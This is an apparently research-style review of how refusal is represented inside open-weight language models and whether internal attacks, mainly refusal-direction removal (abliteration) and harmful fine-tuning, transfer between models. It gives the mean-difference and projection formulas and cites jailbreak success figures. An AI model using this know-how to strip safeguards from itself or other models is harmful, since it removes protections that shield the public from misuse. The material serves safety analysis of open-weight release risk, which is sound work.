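# Transferable internal attacks on the safeguards of open-weight models

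## Open weights, refusal training and attacks from inside the model

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests before release, but someone with the parameters can undo that training. One way is to find and suppress the internal signal that accompanies a refusal. If a signal found in one model also works in the next one released, an attacker gets a head start on every new model. Otherwise, the attacker has to start again, which may or may not take much work. Researchers can measure this head start, but the measurements are easy to misread because "attack", "transfer" and "success" each have several meanings.

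### Weights, activations and refusal

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two open-weight models has 116.8 billion weights. The model fits in a 60.8 GiB file and runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor.

Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns an input into an output. They exist only while the model runs, and they differ from text to text. In gpt-oss-120b, each token (a word or a piece of one) passes through 36 layers, and the model carries 2,880 numbers for it from layer to layer. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions. A direction in that space is a way for the numbers to shift together, and the refusal direction is the one along which requests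 the model refuses differ from those it answers.

A model learns to refuse late in its training. It first learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, and it acquires most of its core knowledge then, according to evidence reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The developer then trains it on conversations, using examples and rewards that make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. This later training changes what the model tends to do with its knowledge but mostly leaves the knowledge in place, and Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. An attacker who defeats refusal therefore doesn't need to teach the model much.

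### What a host can add

When a developer hosts a model on its own servers, refusal training is only one of several safeguards. The developer can also screen requests and replies with separate classifiers, watch for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are and ban some of them. These other safeguards depend on control over access, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of open and closed models. Once the weights are public, only the safeguards trained into them remain. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which is useful to well-meaning businesses, but anyone running the model can leave the filter out.

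A company that hosts its own model can also withdraw an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that it could neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

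*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from models that a company keeps for internal use, through hosted access, to releases that include training data and code as well as weights. The attacks discussed here require only the weights. Open weights also allow private hosting, versions that no provider can withdraw, and safety research that requires access to a model's internals. It is hard to see how a developer could offer these benefits while withholding the access an attacker needs.

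### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. With open weights, the attacker can do about as much as any threat model allows. The attacker has every weight, can read and alter every activation, can make any number of unmonitored attempts on a private machine, and keeps the model permanently.

The unlimited attempts matter more than they might seem to. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

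$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, consider an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts ($p = 0.01$). In 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%. A host might notice 90 suspicious requests from one account, but nobody would notice them if the attacker ran the model on a laptop. The attacker can also modify the model repeatedly without being noticed and keep only the best version.

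Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used this kind of search to test 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that left the model's abilities largely intact. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, including five that researchers had specially hardened.

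The threat model covers what attackers could do, whether or not people commonly do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. It adds that such actors may use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones. The risk from an attack therefore depends partly on the skill it requires, because more people could carry out a method that requires less.

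### Three routes past refusal

An input attack works through the text or image given to the model and does not change the weights. It may be a fictional framing, a translation into a rare language, or a string of characters found by computer search. Attackers can also use input attacks on hosted models, but there they have to get past the host's filters as well.

Simple techniques are enough to get past the safeguards of some open-weight models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used them to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu AI, and the study compared an open model without added protections to closed models with every protection switched on. AISI found that DeepSeek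 V4-Pro occasionally refused its cybersecurity tasks, and got round the refusals by asking again.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found more mixed results when it tested the previous GLM model, as reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, but it never refused when asked to develop a software exploit step by step without the malicious framing. CAISI treats all its prompt-based figures as a lower bound on misuse, because whoever runs the model can remove its refusals by modifying its internals.

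There are two main ways of doing that. The first, harmful fine-tuning, continues the model's training on examples of compliance, changing the weights so that the model refuses less. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed a model's safeguards. Larger models do not appear to be better protected. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models of 32 and 70 billion parameters and reached harmfulness scores of 0.86 and 0.93, at or above the level of 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal to some extent, so a business adapting a model for its own purposes can damage the safeguards by accident.

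Direction removal, often called abliteration, involves no further training. The attacker locates the refusal direction by comparing activations, then suppresses it, either while the model runs or by permanently editing the weights. The direction is a list of a few thousand numbers that might conceivably be carried over to another model, whereas fine-tuning produces a large set of altered weights that belong to one model.

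Harmful fine-tuning and direction removal are both internal attacks, but results for one do not establish how well the other works. Eight of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* use fine-tuning. The ninth perturbs the model's internal representations at run time and had comparatively mild effects on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Because this procedure differs from removing a refusal direction, the result is little evidence about direction removal. An attacker can also prune a model, compress it, merge it with another or train a second model on its outputs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists all of these among the changes a developer should consider before release, and concludes that current safeguards typically fail across this range of changes.

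### Copying, translating and repeating

Suppose an attacker has found the refusal direction $r_A$ in a source model A, and a developer then releases a target model B. People use "transfer" for three things the attacker might do next.

*Copying* means using $r_A$ in B unchanged. This is often impossible because the direction must have as many numbers as B's activations. The two gpt-oss models both use 2,880 numbers per token, so a direction from one would fit the other, but they have 36 and 24 layers, so the attacker would still have to decide which layers correspond. Matching sizes are also far from enough to ensure that the direction works in B.

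*Translating* means learning a mapping $f$ from A's activation space to B's, typically by running both models on the same texts and matching up their activations, and then using $f(r_A)$ in B. The two models can differ in size, but the attacker has to run B to fit the mapping, which takes extra computation.

*Repeating* means applying the original method to B from the beginning to obtain B's own direction, $r_B$. Only the method carries over from A. A paper reporting that one method removes refusal from ten models has shown that the method is general, but not that anything found in one of those models is useful in another. Readers who take "the attack transfers" to mean the latter will overestimate how much models share.

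The cost question concerns copying and translating, with repeating as the yardstick:

$$\text{saving} = \text{cost of repeating} - \text{cost of copying or translating}.$$

Transfer can therefore save an attacker no more than the work of repeating the attack on the new model. If finding a direction in each model takes little work, even perfect transfer saves almost nothing. The exception is when a developer has made the target's own direction hard to find. A direction imported from another model might then achieve something that repeating the attack could not, which would make it worth more than the work it saves.

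### Scoring an attack

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Many studies compute it by searching each reply for stock apologies. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model answers under attack. When several attempts are allowed, a request usually counts as answered if any attempt succeeds. Both rates depend heavily on what counts as an answer.

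Nguyen and colleagues ran eight input attacks on three small models with 50 requests each. Translation into rare languages ranked first of the eight when success was judged by phrase matching (144 of 150 cases) and last when a language model graded the content of the replies (4 of 150). On one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies selected for review had just translated the request back into English. The team also gave Llama 2 the 50 unaltered requests, 100 times each. At least one reply counted as a success for every request under phrase matching, for half of the requests under the language model's grading, and for about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

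The grader followed a scheme that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, devised to measure how useful a reply would be to the person asking:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a reply that is neither specific nor convincing. The team compared this and other measures with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On the 0-to-1 scale, phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while the new score overstated it by 0.01. The input attacks that best overcame refusal also tended to make models less capable, and Souly and colleagues traced much of the gap to this side effect. CAISI similarly found that jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's replies.

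A broken model is hard to score because phrase matching and content grading err in opposite directions. If an internal edit damages a model so badly that it produces only word salad, phrase matching rates it as completely unsafe because its replies contain no apologies. A content grader gives it a harmfulness score close to zero, so it looks as safe as a model that refuses everything. Content grading can make a milder form of this error with unedited models. Hossain and colleagues measured a harmfulness of 0.31 for the base version of Mistral-7B and 0.64 for the instruction-tuned version, and their reading of the outputs suggests that the base model scored lower largely because it was bad at following instructions.

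Content graders can also err in the other direction, because they rate whether a reply is specific and convincing, and a fluent reply can be both and still be wrong. When Hossain and colleagues set their search to maximise harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%, but the model still scored as harmful. Such a model would probably not be much help to anyone. They therefore counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its original MMLU-Pro score. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a general test can miss damage to one particular skill, but in their data a fall of that size on MMLU-Pro came with a similar fall on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding in 79% to 89% of cases. A claim that direction removal has worked, on the original model or on a new one,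 needs both a graded harmfulness score and capability scores from before and after the edit.

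## How refusal is represented inside a model

The usual definition of the refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Refusal, which developers work hard to train, seemed to depend on one dimension out of thousands. Later researchers have repeated the result, but have also found other directions with the same effect, and models that refuse more often when the standard direction is removed.

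### A difference between two averages

To define the direction, take a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, run the model on both, and record its activations at the same point in its processing. Average each group and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The vector $r$ runs from the harmless average to the harmful one. Dividing it by its length gives $\hat r$, which keeps only the direction. Each layer and token position gives a different candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing the model's other behaviour little. The refusal direction they report is therefore partly a product of this search.

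Removing the direction from an activation $x$ means subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation, with a harmless average of (1, 2) and a harmful average of (4, 6). Then $r$ = (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). Take a harmful request at (5, 5). Its coordinate along $\hat r$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so removal gives

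$$(5, 5) - 7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

The new point has a coordinate of zero along $\hat r$, and its component perpendicular to $\hat r$ is unchanged. The same operation moves both averages to (−0.32, 0.24), which removes the difference between them. Adding $r$ to the harmless average instead gives (1, 2) + (3, 4) = (4, 6), the harmful average.

Removing the direction also changes the activations for harmless requests, whose average coordinate along $\hat r$ falls from 2.2 to 0 in this example. If all of a model's activations had a large coordinate along $\hat r$ for reasons unrelated to refusal, setting that coordinate to zero would disrupt the model on every text it processed.

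### Two causal tests

A difference between averages is only a correlation, and the model might represent something along $r$ that has no effect on its output. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the effects of removing and adding the direction. They first removed it while each model responded to 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the model had previously refused. Refusals fell sharply and unsafe answers rose. When they added the direction during 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

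*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeats the removal test on four models. Removing the estimated direction cut refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%. Removing a random direction changed nothing, so the drop depends on which direction is removed.

Removing the refusal direction also did little general damage in the original study. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error. The exception was a consistent drop on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

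In some models, the strength of the effect depended on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The edited Llama 2 7B answered 22.6% of a set of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher Llama figure is the relevant one for open-weight risk. However, the gap shows that refusal in Llama 2 didn't depend entirely on the one direction.

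Arditi and colleagues call their work "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to extract the refusal direction. The name describes what the direction does, but they leave open what it represents. It might be harm, danger or a concept with no simple name.

### Why training might leave so compact a signal

One explanation for a nearly one-dimensional refusal signal is that refusals in training sets tend to open with the same few words. A model can fit such data by learning one internal shift that makes those words likely and applying it to every sort of harmful request. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) gives evidence for this explanation. When the first words of the refusals were concentrated on a few openings, training changed activations along few dimensions and left a nearly one-dimensional refusal signal. Direction removal worked better when the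 signal was more concentrated.

A second explanation is that the refusal signal forms late in training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout its training. OLMo's representation of moral content was nearly final by the end of pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text. The finished model's refusal direction, however, had a cosine of just 0.155 with its nearest precursor at that stage, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 that they are perpendicular. Later training had mostly built the refusal direction anew, along a direction in which the model's activations otherwise vary little. Removing a direction that the model barely uses for anything else should do little damage to its other abilities, which fits the small losses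 in capability.

The signal may not be entirely new, however. A cosine of 0.155 is about twice the value expected under Reblitz-Richardson's stricter chance comparison. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also reviews earlier work that found models already refuse a fair amount before any safety training. In addition, OLMo-3 refuses relatively little to begin with. Removing its direction lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero, which leaves little room to measure how strong the effect is.

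### One direction or several

Even if removing one direction stops refusal, removing a different one might too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used optimisation, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions with three properties: removal makes the model answer harmful requests, addition makes it refuse harmless ones, and removal leaves ordinary answers unchanged. Removing the directions they found was about as effective at stopping refusal as removing those found by subtracting averages, and it lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less on average.

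They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, a cone is the set of all combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

leaving out the zero vector. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, with directions throughout each cone that controlled refusal. Performance became patchier as the number of dimensions grew, and more slowly in larger models.

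The directions in a cone might still all reflect a single mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can interact, because later layers compute from the output of earlier ones. When the team removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the expression of the other unchanged in every layer considered. They still found several directions that approximately met this standard. Each worked better than a random direction, though those found later in the search were less effective. In the smallest Gemma model, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the original direction.

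This is good evidence against a unique refusal direction, but somewhat weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. The team optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced by manipulating the original direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have limited how much the directions could differ.

Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal, including refusals of criminal requests, of questions too vague to answer, and of requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6. These directions differ substantially but are still much more similar than two random directions, which would have a cosine close to zero in a space of this size.

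Adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests whichever one the team used, and it refused harmless requests about as often. What changed was the style of the refusal: one direction produced moral disapproval, another reminders that the model is not human. Removal gave a very different picture. On a common pool of harmful requests that Qwen 7B had refused, removing a single type's direction reversed anywhere from 1% to 74% of the refusals. In Gemma no single type reversed more than 14%. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types reversed 87% in Qwen, 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama 3 8B. (The low Gemma figures sit awkwardly with another result in the same paper, that removing the safety-derived direction made most safety refusals collapse.)

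Simple geometry suggests why adding is so much more forgiving. Suppose refusal depends on a shared core direction $g$, and someone uses a direction $d$ whose cosine with $g$ is $c$. Adding $d$ pushes the activation along $g$ by $c$ times the amount added, so a larger dose makes up for poor alignment. Removal has no dose to increase. If an activation lies along $g$ with size $a$, removing $d$ leaves

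$$a(1-c^2)$$

along $g$. With $c = 0.5$, three quarters of the signal survives. Real models are not this tidy, but the asymmetry matches what Joad and colleagues measured.

They also decomposed the activations into smaller features and found a core shared by many refusal types, plus a long tail of features tied to particular styles and subjects. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, which compared safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge. They wrote 213 matched sets of requests on the same topics and in the same format, and the two refusal directions had peak cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. The matching may explain why these values are higher than those of Joad and colleagues, whose categories also differed in subject matter. A classifier trained to spot safety refusals from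 activations recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance.

These results suggest that refusal has a shared core with several usable directions around it. A single direction approximates this well when the requests used to compute it resemble those it is tested on.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

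$r$ is computed from averages over harmful requests and over harmless ones. A model usually refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so this comparison doesn't separate recognising harm from declining to help. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes them using cases such as harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template text that follows it grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

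The team then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is a little ambiguous because "No" is both the correct answer and a natural way to begin a refusal. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, its researchers accepted that the refusal direction may produce the opening words of a refusal without any deeper decision to decline. That would fit the explanation based on repetitive training data.

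Because of this separation, a model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful. Some input attacks weakened the refusal signal without removing this representation, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed it.

In Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and major Indian languages, the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026, *Decided Upstream, Written Late*). Adding the harm direction throughout the generation of a reply restored refusal in 65% of the cases where the model had complied with a malicious request, compared with about 13% for a random direction. Adding the direction computed from the refusals themselves did not reliably produce refusal, although that direction tracked the behaviour well. This last test covered only a handful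 of cases, but it suggests that the clearest marker of refusal may not be its cause.

The trigger for refusal also seems to vary between models. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson traced refusal mainly to a narrow harm signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal drew on much broader moral content, and removing the refusal direction also cut the model's accuracy at moral judgment from 75% to 60%. Removing random directions did not cause this loss. His results for Qwen were inconclusive, and for gpt-oss-20b he had only correlational evidence.

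### The same direction in 14 languages

The refusal direction computed from English requests also works in other languages, which suggests that it does not merely track English phrases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well. In the three models the team tested this way, compliance approached or exceeded 90% in nearly all languages. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

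Yoruba was the exception, mainly because there was little refusal to remove. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, against 2% in English. Removing the refusal direction still raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker refusal outside English to harmful and harmless requests lying closer together along this direction, so that fewer harmful ones trigger a refusal. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that English and the Indian languages shared a harm direction (cosine about 0.9), but the parts of the model active in the late layers, where it forms the refusal, differed almost completely between English and the others.

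Wang and colleagues used machine translation for both the requests and the grading of replies, and they scored compliance rather than usefulness. Neither weakness seems likely to explain such a large and consistent effect.

### From text to tools

The refusal direction generalizes less well when a model can use tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched requests with and without access to tools such as wire transfers and patient records. Between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in conversation led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available.

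Activity along the refusal direction dropped in the tool setting in four of the five models, and lower activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. But restoring the activity to its level in conversation prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, almost entirely because the model stopped calling tools. The direction appears to influence whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

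The team also repeated the original removal test on ordinary text requests, with results that look like a contradiction of Arditi and colleagues:

| Model | Harmful requests refused before removal | Refused after removal | Side effects, as a multiple of the original study's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68% | 33% | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 33% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 59% | 2.8 |
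| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 94% | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | 100% | 113 |

The last column shows how far removing the direction shifted the model's predictions on harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues took each model's direction from the point where the harmful and harmless averages were farthest apart. Arditi and colleagues chose directions by their effect on behaviour and rejected those with large side effects. Only Command R's direction would have passed Arditi and colleagues' check, and Command R showed the largest fall in refusal. Removing Gemma's direction did so much damage that Gupta and colleagues had to correct the direction for the model's average activation before they could get a meaningful refusal rate.

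The rise in Qwen and Gemma is evidence that the largest difference between averages can be the wrong thing to remove. It is only weak evidence that these families have no removable refusal direction, because Wang and colleagues had nearly abolished refusal in earlier models from both. For Qwen3 and Llama, other candidates passed the side-effect check, so a better choice might have worked, but for Mistral and Gemma, no candidate in the searched range passed.

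### What a single direction does not promise

Arditi and colleagues repeated one method on 13 models, which is not evidence of transfer between them. The language experiments are not evidence of it either, because all 14 languages run through the same weights, while a newly released model has different weights.

A model's refusal direction can shift with the setting even when its weights are fixed. Gupta and colleagues computed the direction separately for text and tool requests, and in Llama 3.1 70B the two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.21. By the geometry above, removing one would leave about 96% of a signal that lay along the other. A single direction that worked on every model would have to hold across a much bigger change than the switch from text to tool requests.

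When a model has several working refusal directions, a direction borrowed from another model has more chances to match one. The benefit is limited because the match still has to be close, and models differ in what triggers a refusal and in what else breaks when the signal is removed. Adding the borrowed direction to a new model is also not a fair test of whether removing it would stop refusals. The model might refuse everything when the direction is added, as Gemma did with all 11 of Joad and colleagues' directions, and still refuse harmful requests when the same direction is removed.

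## Why a direction copied from one model fails in another

A refusal direction copied unchanged from one model into another will usually do almost nothing there, even when the two models give the same answers. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for a very simple network and found a similar pattern in trained models. They wanted to explain why some attacks transfer easily between models while others hardly transfer at all.

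### Text attacks transferred and image attacks did not

The attacks known to transfer easily between models were text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a computer search to find strings of characters that made the open model Vicuna comply with harmful requests. They then added the strings to 388 harmful requests and tested them on commercial models whose weights they had never seen. The better of two strings raised GPT-3.5's compliance from 1.8% to 34.3% and GPT-4's from 8.0% to 34.5%, while Claude 2 complied with none of the requests. When success with any of several strings counted, compliance was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this made the OpenAI models easier to attack. These models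 are now obsolete, but the results made transfer look like a general property of jailbreaks.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested image attacks on more than 40 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Every optimised image worked on the model it was made for, and an image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a language model or a vision component with the source. Vision-language models had looked like easier targets because an attacker can adjust an image smoothly, whereas text has to change one token at a time.

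Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found the same in Chameleon, a model that converts images into tokens. Images made for individual requests drew harmful answers from Chameleon-7B 47.5% of the time when they passed through its normal image processing. The same images never worked on the 30-billion-parameter version, and they raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.6, a model from another family, only from 8.8% to 10.0%. Text strings from Chameleon-7B transferred better to LLaVA but not reliably across models, with success rates of up to 41.3% on LLaVA and no more than 6.3% on Chameleon-30B.

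### Two networks with identical outputs

Gupta and colleagues argue that the difference lies in where an attack enters the model. Models can all read the same text, but each builds its own internal representation of it. To separate the two, they consider a network that computes

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ activations, and $w$ is a list of $H$ weights that turn those activations into a single output. The output can be treated as the model's tendency to comply with a harmful request.

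Now build a second network from the first. Choose any invertible matrix $Q$ (one whose effect another matrix can undo) and set

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w.$$

The two changes cancel:

$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

The networks therefore give the same output for every input, although their activations may be very different. An input attack only replaces $x$ with another input, so it does the same harm to both networks.

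An internal attack adds some vector $\delta$ to the activations. In the first network this changes the output by $w\cdot\delta$. Adding the same $\delta$ to the second gives

$$\tilde w\cdot(\tilde\phi(x)+\delta) = w\cdot\phi(x) + w\cdot(Q\delta).$$

The attack does the same harm to both networks only if

$$w\cdot(Q\delta) = w\cdot\delta.$$

Suppose there are two activations, with $w$ = (3, 4) and $\delta$ = (0.6, 0.8). The attack changes the first network's output by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, then $Q\delta$ = (−0.8, 0.6), and the second network's output changes by 3 × (−0.8) + 4 × 0.6 = 0. If $Q$ is a half turn, the change is −5, so the attack makes the second network less compliant. If $Q$ is a turn of only 10 degrees, the change is still about 4.9.

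For one particular $\delta$, the condition is a single equation that many matrices satisfy. It holds for every $\delta$ only if $Q^\top w = w$, which means that the second network must read its output along the same direction as the first.

The attack also works in the second network if it is converted to that network's coordinates. Adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ there changes the output by exactly $w\cdot\delta$, so an attacker who knew $Q$ could convert the attack perfectly. Real attackers would have to estimate such a mapping. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a mapped refusal direction worked in the target model, while a random direction did not.

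### A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions

How badly copying fails depends on $Q$. Gupta and colleagues work out the case where $Q$ is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and every orientation is equally likely. Suppose the attacker can add a vector of only a certain length. The most harmful choice in the source model points along $w$. The transfer ratio, meaning the harm to the target divided by the harm to the source, is then

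$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. A ratio of 1 means that the attack works equally well on both models, 0 means that it does nothing to the target, and a negative ratio means that it backfires.

The average and spread of $R$ follow from symmetry. Scale $w$ to length 1 and choose the axes so that it lies along the first one. A random rotation sends it to a random point on the unit sphere in $H$ dimensions, and $R$ is the first coordinate of that point. Each point is as likely as its mirror image, so $R$ averages zero. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/H$. Therefore

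$$\mathbb{E}[R]=0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(R)=\frac{1}{H}.$$

The average size of $R$, ignoring its sign, takes a little more work and comes to

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

Several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have a width of $H = 4096$. The standard deviation of $R$ is then 1/64, or about 0.016, and its average size is about 0.012. A copied attack would typically have a little over 1% of its original effect, and half the time that effect would be in the wrong direction. For the chance of a larger effect, the paper gives the bound

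$$\Pr(|R|\ge t)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(H-1)t^2}{2}\right).$$

With $t = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $2e^{-20.475}$, or about $2.6\times10^{-9}$. The chance of keeping at least a tenth of the effect, with either sign, is below 3 in a billion.

An attacker could try to compensate by adding a larger vector. At a typical ratio of 0.012, the vector would have to be about 80 times as long. Almost all of it would push the model in directions unrelated to refusal, so the model would probably stop producing sensible text before the attack worked.

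That option isn't available when the attack removes a direction. By the geometry in the previous section, removing a randomly rotated direction would eliminate, on average, only 1/4096 of the target's refusal signal, so the model would keep refusing much as before.

### Experiments on trained models

The closest practical equivalent to the two-network example is a group of models that differ only in their random seed. Gupta and colleagues trained ten such image classifiers, using the same architecture and the same pictures, and each reached about 95% accuracy. The team then looked for a single perturbation that would make a classifier mistake pictures of one class for another.

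Perturbations added to the pixels worked on the other classifiers about as well as on their source, or slightly less well, but those added to the activations usually worked only on their source. Neither enlarging the perturbation nor optimising it against as many as seven classifiers at once improved transfer. Perturbations in the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the classifiers' activations had not yet diverged much. This is fairly strong evidence that a different seed alone blocks most internal transfer, at least in small classifiers.

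For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors placed before the request. These vectors take the place of those that real words would produce, and they need not correspond to any text. The team grouped eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families by width, so that a soft prompt made for one would fit the others in its group. They attacked each model five times, and a separate language model rated how helpful and harmful the replies were. The soft prompts overwhelmingly failed on models other than the ones they were made for.

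Some of those failures are weak evidence against transfer, because the attack was unstable and some soft prompts barely worked on their source model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their conclusions about language models. But soft prompts that worked on their source model also generally failed on other models, which is stronger evidence.

None of these experiments copied a refusal direction. The argument that a copied direction would fail is based on the algebra and on results from soft prompts, a different internal attack. Soft prompts enter at the start of the model, while direction removal acts on activations deeper inside it. If deeper attacks transfer less well between language models, as they did between the classifiers, a refusal direction should be harder to copy than a soft prompt.

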